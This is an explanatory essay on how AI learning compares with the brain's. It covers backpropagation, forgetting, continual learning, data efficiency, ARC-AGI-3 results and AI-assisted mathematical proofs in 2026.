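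They found signs of prospective configuration in people. In an earlier experiment, volunteers moved a stick while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, the volunteers sometimes felt the "blue" push with a red background. This changed how they moved the next time they saw blue, as if the push had made them think of blue. A small network that used prospective configuration reproduced the effect. The same network trained with backpropagation did not, because backpropagation never changes connections from an inactive neuron.

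This is good evidence that backpropagation is not the best method for every kind of learning. However, the networks were tiny compared with language models, and the settling phase takes a lot of computation on ordinary chips. The simulations also used matching forward and return connections, so that objection still stands.

Predictive coding also has something in common with backpropagation. In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) point out that once a predictive coding network has settled, errors spread through it in the same pattern as in backpropagation. The resulting weight changes differ only because the neurons' activity has shifted. Max and colleagues also built a simulated cortex that comes close to backpropagation without several of its implausible features. One type of cell carries errors and another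 carries ordinary activity. Both work continuously, so learning doesn't need a separate phase. The model learned about as well as ordinary networks, even with many brain areas. This shows that cells could do something like backpropagation, but it doesn't show that they do. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes another possible method, in which each cell calculates its error in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons.

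Recordings from living animals now support one feature that these models share. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether each neuron gets its own teaching signal or all neurons get a general one, like a coach telling the whole team that it played badly. Nobody normally knows which of a mouse's neurons should become more active for it to do better, so the researchers decided this themselves. They chose two groups of four or five neurons and linked them to a striped pattern on a screen. The pattern turned towards a target when the first group was more active than the second, and the mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached the target.

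The mice learned to do this within about a week, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. Francioni and colleagues compared activity in the neurons' cell bodies with activity in their outer dendrites. In all six mice, dendrite signals were relatively strong in the first group and relatively weak in the second when the mouse was getting closer to the target, and the pattern reversed when it was moving away. In further experiments, switching on nearby cells that inhibit the dendrites eliminated the teaching signals and disrupted learning.

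So at least some neurons in the cortex receive signals that match their own part in a task, which backpropagation provides and a general reward signal does not. But the dendrite signals tracked only whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas the signals in classic backpropagation reflect how large it is. Francioni and colleagues don't yet know where the dendrite signals come from, or how much they change connections and how much they just help the mouse with the task at that moment.

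### Does the brain have a better method?

"Brains and backprop" sets out a tempting argument about what the brain's way of learning means for AI. The brain outperforms AI at many tasks while using about as much energy as a laptop. If it does this without backpropagation, evolution must have found a better algorithm, and AI needs a conceptual breakthrough to catch up. If the brain does use backpropagation, engineers already have the right method and mainly need to improve it and scale it up.

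The post itself points out a gap in this argument, which works only if evolution could have produced backpropagation but ended up with something else. The fact that animals have legs instead of wheels doesn't show that legs work better on a road, because there may be no series of small steps by which an animal could evolve wheels. Evolution may similarly have been limited to learning methods that living cells could carry out.

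Readers of the post found other weaknesses. One pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate slopes. The brain might follow the same slopes but find them in another way, just as firms in a competitive supply chain can work out what to change from prices, without anybody calculating it centrally. The brain's method would then be different from backpropagation without being better. Another reader suggested that people's advantage comes from what they are born with rather than how they learn. Children may pick up grammar from hearing limited speech because they have inborn expectations about grammar, which would help under any learning rule.

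Comparing methods directly on the same task, as Song and colleagues did, is more informative. Their results suggest that backpropagation is weaker when a network has to learn from one experience at a time. Averaging over large batches of examples removes much of this weakness, and a data centre can do that easily, although an animal can't. The difference from the brain may therefore not be a handicap in pretraining, but it matters more for a system that has to learn while it is in use.

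### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Most language models keep their weights fixed while people use them. Continuing to train them during use would not be enough for them to learn well, because new training can overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the ice cream model has learned that a = 3 on a busy street, and the seller moves to a quiet street with one sale per hour of sunshine. If the model trains only on the new days, a falls to 1, and its forecasts for the busy street become too low. Larger networks have more capacity to represent both streets, but they still use many of the same weights for different things.

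In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting with 20 invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on one fact at a time, and after the twentieth they asked it questions about the first 19. Some questions only required it to recall a fact, while others required it to use one, for example to work out that a Zorvathine container couldn't hold liquid nitrogen.

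The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training for each fact just repeated the same statement, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. In a separate test, varied training on later facts helped the model remember earlier ones. It remembered a fact about 45% of the time if ten later facts came with varied examples, and about 8% of the time if they didn't. How it had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference.

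The forgotten facts had not disappeared completely. O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. The repeated statements had raised the probability the model gave to the fact, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Much of the forgetting was therefore a failure to use facts the model still partly retained, which suggests that better training could prevent some of it.

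Broad training also seems to cause much less forgetting than a series of narrow lessons. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six models from three families that continued their pretraining on newer text. All three families learned new facts, though one gained only a little, and five of the six models got better at answering questions about the period before their original training ended.

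A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks, using labelled photographs and reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network, which has too few layers to learn complicated patterns.

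### The case for learning without end

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked on the plasticity experiments, thinks a system whose weights never change lacks a central part of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that learn from their own experience. They explain why in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

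Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any mind inside it, not least because it contains many other minds. Any system therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. No amount of training in advance can prepare it for everything. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace an assumption that had held for decades.

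Some researchers don't think that artificial training data can replace experience. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what good training data looked like, which they wouldn't need to do if the drone learned from its own flights.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and proposes giving each weight its own step size and having the system learn which weights should move quickly and which should hardly move. For instance, if the eye connection in the bear's network had a step size close to zero, nearly all the correction would go to the sound connection, and the smell prediction would stay at almost 1. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on the design, includes this proposal along with a requirement that every part of the system learn continually.

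The other change is meant to preserve the network's ability to learn. Networks start with random weights, which give training a variety of possible features to build on, but training gradually uses up that variety. Sutton's method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which are useful.

Sutton and Javed have not yet shown that these ideas work in a large language model. Javed says they couldn't simply be added to an existing model, because the system has to learn its step sizes from the start. Javed also expects performance to get worse before it gets better. Sutton hopes for a new generation of such methods within a couple of years. The plasticity results are good evidence that standard training has a problem with long series of tasks, but they aren't evidence that a solution will work at larger scale.

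Sutton also goes further than the evidence when he doubts that a system that no longer learns could have the expertise of someone with a PhD. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that it could, at least for work it can finish using what it knows and what it can write down. They are weaker evidence about jobs in which the important facts are local and keep changing. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, summarises Sutton's view as being that language models will need a new architecture however large they become, because they can't learn on the job.

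### How far can notes and long inputs go?

A common reply is that a model's weights don't need to change if it can look things up. It can keep a user's instructions, past mistakes and useful facts in a file and read the relevant parts later. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that stores new information in an external network of linked facts. Since its weights never change, storing a new fact can't damage an old one. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, a model with the relevant fact in its input answered 91% of questions correctly. The grading was more generous than for the 46% result above, but a single fact is clearly easier to use from the input than from the weights.

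Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the input, but thinks the weights have to change too. Notes in the input work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills. A restaurant's opening hours fit on one line, but a chef's sense of when a sauce is ready would be hard to write down at any length. A model's existing skills also limit how well it can use notes.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight learning methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Some rewrote the model's instructions or notes, while others changed its weights. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. A method that kept improving the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. The weights hadn't changed, but the new instructions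 no longer suited finance. A system can therefore forget without any change to its weights if it replaces its notes instead of adding to them.

No single method did everything well. The only one that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels changed the model's weights, using an earlier version of the model as a teacher to keep it from drifting too far. But methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated facts. In tests based on month-to-month changes in Wikipedia, reinforcement learning was best at updating the model's beliefs, although unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. In tasks where the model's earlier actions affected its later ones, both a file of notes and further training helped, but success still fell as the chain of actions grew longer.

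Some companies already update their models' weights using data from users. Javed cites the coding tool Cursor, which, as he understands it, collects data from large numbers of users and trains its model on all of it together. Large batches reduce the risk of forgetting, but a user who wants to teach the model something unusual has to compete with everybody else. *CLaaS* (2026) instead trains a model on feedback about its work while it is in use, mixing in earlier experiences so that it doesn't forget them.

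As of late 2026, developers can add a large body of new knowledge to a model's weights, and a deployed model can keep notes on what a user has told it. Neither method yet lets a single copy keep learning skills from its own experience for years, as a person does in a job. This weakness should matter most in long projects in unfamiliar surroundings. An AI system that had to run a restaurant for ten years would depend on its notes and on whatever its developers included in the next version. A human chef would keep learning every evening, but nobody could copy the chef's skills into other people the way developers can copy a trained model.

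## Does AI's need for more data limit it?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by age 18, or about 280 million tokens, though Patel uses a rounder figure of 200 million. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel describes as close to a million times more.

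The ratio depends a lot on the model. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a young adult's 200 million, and 300 trillion is 1.5 million times. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (75,000 times) and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion (200,000 times). A ratio of a million is therefore at the high end, but even 50,000 is a very large gap.

Patel finds similar gaps in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 earlier years count as practice, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Tesla's mileage is in that range. Its customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its self-driving software under supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years, though Tesla may not have trained on all of it. People can also learn within hours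 to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks companies have mostly found more and better data. One piece of evidence is that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a strong model's answers, but they can't copy its training tricks that way, so Patel infers from the short gap that data matters more. This is weak evidence, because training tricks also spread when researchers publish their methods or change employers.

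### Evolution and the senses

A common explanation for why people need less data than AI is that evolution gave them the equivalent of pretraining, as Buckman's comparison suggests. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store a trained network, which Buckman concedes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good measures of error to learn from, while the equivalent of training the weights happens within each lifetime.

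Even a small inherited drive can save a learner a lot of time. Curiosity, for example, could easily fit into a genome. In some video games, rewards are so rare that random play almost never earns one. Programmers can add a reward for reaching unfamiliar places, which keeps the learner exploring until it finds the game's own rewards. Agent57, a DeepMind program that used exploration rewards, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari test, though it needed far more play than a person would.

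Patel's other reply is harder to answer. If pretraining only makes up for the evolution that humans have already been through, a pretrained model should then learn further skills with as little teaching and practice as an educated adult needs. Someone who can already program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, for work as specific as turning old documents into polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try it once or twice.

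But a pretrained model can learn some things quickly. It can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading the manual once, because the manual fits in its input. It needs a lot of training data for skills that nobody has managed to put in a manual, or that it has to perform reliably without one.

Another explanation is that children learn from far more than words. Patel estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels before adulthood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousand times less than a leading model gets. But a child receives more data than a model if it is counted in bits. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries roughly 10 bits a second. If the second eye adds 20%, a child receives about 2.4 quadrillion bits in the 200 million waking seconds before the age of 12. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits each,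 contain a fifteenth as much.

Neither count explains much about intelligence, because people can do without most of this data. Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of it is visual, yet people born blind are as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in well under 200 million tokens of language, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. A blind child can pick things up, ask questions and find out what happens, which a model in pretraining cannot. This makes the child's data more useful per bit.

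### Prior knowledge

People also bring knowledge to a new task that an untrained network has to acquire. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues used a simple platform game to test how much this knowledge matters. They changed the game's appearance but not its rules, for example by replacing objects with plain blocks, disguising the ladders or turning the picture on its side. Individual changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes hardly affected a curiosity-driven AI agent playing a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of objects to rely on.

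Much of a person's speed at a new game therefore comes from what they learned before it, and the same is true of driving. Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's few dozen hours with Waymo's whole training is unfair, since the teenager also has years of life experience. But he thinks AI would do worse in a fair comparison too. He argues that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

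One possible answer is that the resulting model would be too big for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a human brain has over 100 trillion connections between neurons. A small model generally needs more data than a large one to perform as well, so the car's hardware may explain some of the driving gap. But the gap is widest for the largest language models, which run in data centres, where space is much less of a problem.

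### How much data would a larger model save?

Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, which is a rough guess, the brain is 20 times larger. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, gives an estimate of how much data that might save:

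loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers chose to fit the results of many training runs. They found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

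The parameter term, A/N^a, is the error due to the model's limited size. The data term, B/D^b, is the error due to limited training text. Suppose a developer has split a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, and then gets unlimited parameters for free. The data saved can be worked out in four steps:

1. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. At the best split, a small trade in either direction makes no difference. This happens when a times the parameter term equals b times the data term.
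2. The parameter term is therefore b/a, or 0.82, times the data term. If the data term is 0.100, the parameter term is 0.082.
3. Unlimited parameters reduce the parameter term to zero. The data term can then rise to 0.182 without making the total error any worse, an increase of 1.82 times.
4. The data term rises slowly as data shrinks. Halving the data raises it only 1.21 times. Raising it 1.82 times means dividing the data by 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

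The maximum saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit. Their corrected constants, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give a maximum saving of 7.1 times. With the original constants, a model with 20 times as many parameters, the brain's supposed advantage, would save about 4.5 times. Patel, who rounds the maximum to 10, concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

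The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best split between parameters and data. Companies often train a smaller model on more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. A model with a tenth of the ideal number of parameters and ten times the ideal amount of data costs the same to train as the ideal one. By the same formula, a model with unlimited parameters could match its error with about 200 times less data. This is much more than Patel's tenfold, but still far short of 50,000.

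Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to one type of network, trained mostly without repeating text. Nobody knows whether it holds for a gigantic model trained on only 200 million tokens. Repeating text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, and the formula doesn't account for this. The formula predicts average error on text, which is only loosely related to whether a model can do accounts or run an experiment.

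The calculation is therefore good evidence that making today's models bigger won't make them as sample-efficient as people. It doesn't show how much data a different way of learning would need. Byrnes finds it coherent to think of the brain as a gigantic language model whose size makes it efficient, but he doesn't believe it, partly because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

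### Getting more from the same experience

Developers had little reason to use data efficiently while the internet supplied plenty of it, but they have since found some ways to do so. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025), researchers find pairs of related documents in the training text and train a model to write one from the other. They then add new documents written by this model to the training data. In tests with models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have produced. The method reduces the need for original text but uses more computing power.

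Model-based reinforcement learning makes the same trade to reduce the amount of real experience a system needs. Suppose a robot is learning to carry a tray of glasses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it has to carry the tray thousands of times, sometimes dropping it. With a model-based method, it first uses a few real attempts to train a world model, which predicts what will happen after each movement. It can then practise using those predictions without breaking any glasses, and make further real attempts to correct the model's errors.

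EfficientZero V2 (2024) learned 26 Atari games this way, with only about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. The average is much higher partly because it scored many times the human result in a few games. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26. In Private Eye, which gives few rewards and requires planning far ahead, it scored about 100 points, compared with a person's 70,000. People know what to try in such a game, which again suggests that prior knowledge accounts for part of the gap.

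Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft, a task with thousands of steps, without playing the game during training. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on 2,500 hours of recorded play, and the agent practised inside that model. It did much better than earlier agents that used 100 times as much data. With the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model still gained most of the ability to predict the effects of actions that it gained with the full set.

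Byrnes thinks these savings are real but don't narrow the gap with people. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games with an outside simulator and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million figure an important fact about how it learns. People may practise in their heads too, but someone replaying a conversation takes in little that is new, so imagined practice takes the place of new experience rather than adding to it.

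Whether imagined games count as data depends on the purpose. They do for someone studying how brains learn. A company training a robot mostly cares about limiting real practice, where the robot can break things, and can buy more computing power if it has to. But the best results so far are in games, and nobody has shown a world model of this kind that covers everything a language model is asked to do.

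### People and models on the same tasks

Language learning allows the most direct comparison between AI and children. Michael C. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, says toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing about 10 million to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words. Wilkins relies on interviews that Frank and other experts gave to *MIT Technology Review*, not on a new experiment, and GPT-2 is an old design.

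Newer designs learn more from a small amount of text. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about what a child encounters by age 13. In the first contest, the winning models outscored some models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and language understanding. Many entrants tried starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, on the theory that children learn this way, but it helped little. A small amount of text therefore seems to be enough to learn much of grammar, but it does not contain most of the facts and skills that people expect from a modern assistant.

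The way researchers give a test can also make models look worse at generalising than they are. In a sentence such as "the letters that the neighbour beside the shops posts are late", the verb "posts" has to agree with "neighbour", although "shops" is closer. In early tests, models did worse than chance on long sentences of this kind, but only the people in such studies had received instructions. Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that a later researcher put two worked examples in the input. A model with 7 billion parameters then did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion beat them on almost every type of sentence.

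Lappin's review is less favourable to models on reasoning. For example, they do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the test resembles their training data, but their accuracy drops quickly on other material. Lappin concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) looked at what people and models conclude from one to four examples. In their game, a player sees numbers such as 2, 4 and 6 and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong with them. When shown only 15, people tended to accept nearby numbers and multiples of five, while OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted just 15. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched those of a statistical model of good guessing about as closely as people's did.

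Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini behaved as if it chose whichever rule made the examples most likely. The chance of seeing 15 is 1 in 20 if the rule is "multiples of five", which 20 possible numbers fit, but 15 is certain if the rule is "only 15". People seem to consider how strange a rule "only 15" would be, and keep several possibilities open. But seeing 15 doesn't establish that the number 20 also fits the rule, so the study shows more clearly that o1-mini guessed differently from people than that it guessed worse. All the models in the study, including o1-mini, are old by the standards of late 2026.

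A newer experiment does have right answers. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave players four buttons. One turned a light red 90% of the time, and the others did so half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the 90% button. The researchers covered some of the buttons in each round, so players sometimes had to test their second choice.

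People named the right button in about 61% of games, close to the best model's result, while a perfect player would have managed 67.8%. Guiomar and colleagues separated mistakes in choosing what to press from mistakes in interpreting the lights. Several models that reasoned at length interpreted the lights as well as people or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Long reasoning cut the losses from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor button choices by only 3.0. Part of people's sample efficiency may therefore come from knowing what to find out next. Pretraining gives a model no practice at this, because the developer has already chosen the text.

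### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made up of puzzles the solver hasn't seen before. Its creator, François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses small video games with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions this takes.

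In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public had one attempt at each game they saw. The organisation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people beat each one. But on the 25 games it has made public, players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game all ten players succeeded, and in another only 2 of 14 did. The standard for AI systems is the median number of actions taken on each level by the people who completed it.

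The leading models scored below 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% six months later. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. Because the standard leaves out everyone who failed a level, these figures understate Astra's advantage over a typical player.

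The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning setting was "none". The article also objects to comparing 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, because the two scores came from different tests. The standard harness is the better basis for comparing companies' models, but the other is arguably closer to human players' conditions, since people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

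Scores have risen further since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its own harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. In the yearly ARC-AGI-2 contest, which requires systems to run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had concluded that leading models could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered. These results weaken that conclusion for puzzles of this kind.

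Some of these systems learn each new game without changing their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can consult later. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics processor. Tycho, an agent listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can have a helper write a program that simulates the game, check it against what has happened and use it to plan. Tycho solved all the public games for $2,986. Such a program is also a world model, but written in code instead of learned by gradient training.

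People were still cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 games outside the public set, so even if the run covered all of them, it cost at least $171 per game. These figures cover only the playing, but Astra also drew on its pretraining, and the players drew on decades of life experience.

Training without that background is much harder. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of an evaluation set from ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest test in the series, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a different network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A network trained from scratch has no background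 in internet text, but it may still have trained on many puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model that needed an enormous amount of training data can then learn certain new tasks from less experience than people need. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Developers can also use the public games to prepare their models, so the hidden games may be more familiar to a model than to a person who hasn't prepared.

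### When does inefficient training matter?

A company can afford very inefficient training if it uses the result often enough. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model to prepare small firms' accounts. Spread over a billion uses, that is 10 cents per use. No one would spend that much to train one accountant, who can work for only a few clients at a time. Patel makes the same point about a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming competent. Training such a person would make no sense, but a company can train a model on that code once and then use it in billions of sessions.

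Training a model costs more per use when the task is rare. If only 10,000 firms ever needed a particular kind of account, the same training would cost $10,000 per use, and teaching a person would be cheaper. Generalisation is therefore important, because a model may be able to apply what it learned from common accounts to the rare kind. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise worse than people. He was puzzled that they could do so well on tests and still fail so often in practice, and suspected that reinforcement learning or poorly chosen data might be the reason.

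ARC-AGI-3 has weakened that claim for short games, but work may be different. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One possible reason is poor generalisation. Another is that an employee picks up a great deal about an organisation that nobody thinks to include in a task description.

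Inefficiency is a bigger obstacle when practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. A coding model can attempt a problem a thousand times in an afternoon and learn from the attempts that pass the tests. Opening a thousand restaurants to see which ones survive would take years and cost a fortune, and customers' tastes might change in the meantime. A simulation would help only if it predicted customers well, and building one would require much of the experience it was meant to replace. Tasks that nobody has recorded raise a similar problem.

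Patel expects common office tasks to be the easiest to cover with training data, and jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, such as software engineering, to be harder. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more productive.

AI companies hope to get around this problem by automating AI research and using it to find a more data-efficient way for models to learn. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models can do original work even though they need more data than a person to learn. But a proof checker can test thousands of attempts quickly and with little computing power. Testing a new learning method at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's computers, so an automated researcher would have to learn as much as possible from a few results.

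## Where does AI already out-optimise people?

By December 2026, AI systems had beaten the best earlier human results on several problems in mathematics, algorithm design and timed programming. For each problem, a computer can check with little computation whether an answer is right or better than the last one. People helped with every result by choosing an approach or writing the scoring program. The computing cost as little as a few hundred dollars, but companies haven't published the cost of some results.

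### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a blow-up can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

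A group of 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The Navier–Stokes agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

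If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A full count would also include the work of the agents that OpenAI assigned to the other problems.

The closest rivals were also using AI, so it is hard to say what people could have done without it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year. They relied heavily on Claude and on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI denies having seen the work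 and says Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model.

The dispute is about credit, but it also affects any measurement of the search. Someone who knows that a problem is within reach, and roughly which approach works, has far fewer options to try, just as the hints "higher" and "lower" narrow the options for someone guessing a number. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Their proof, also heavily AI-assisted, needs no outside force.

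### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people had ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers and confirmed it. It was much longer than necessary. A version posted five days later, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed, has 76,000 lines.

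Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since student days and chose the approach of combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. Alpöge also found the part of the full problem that corresponded to that setting. Claude then did much of the remaining work, including steps in an area of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered.

No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis in the 167 years before the proof discussed in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo is trying a different approach in a 940-page manuscript, which Masullo says is far from ready. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that AI's earlier successes might have come from famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is weaker here, because people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis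 as a test for advanced AI for decades, so nobody picked it after seeing the result.

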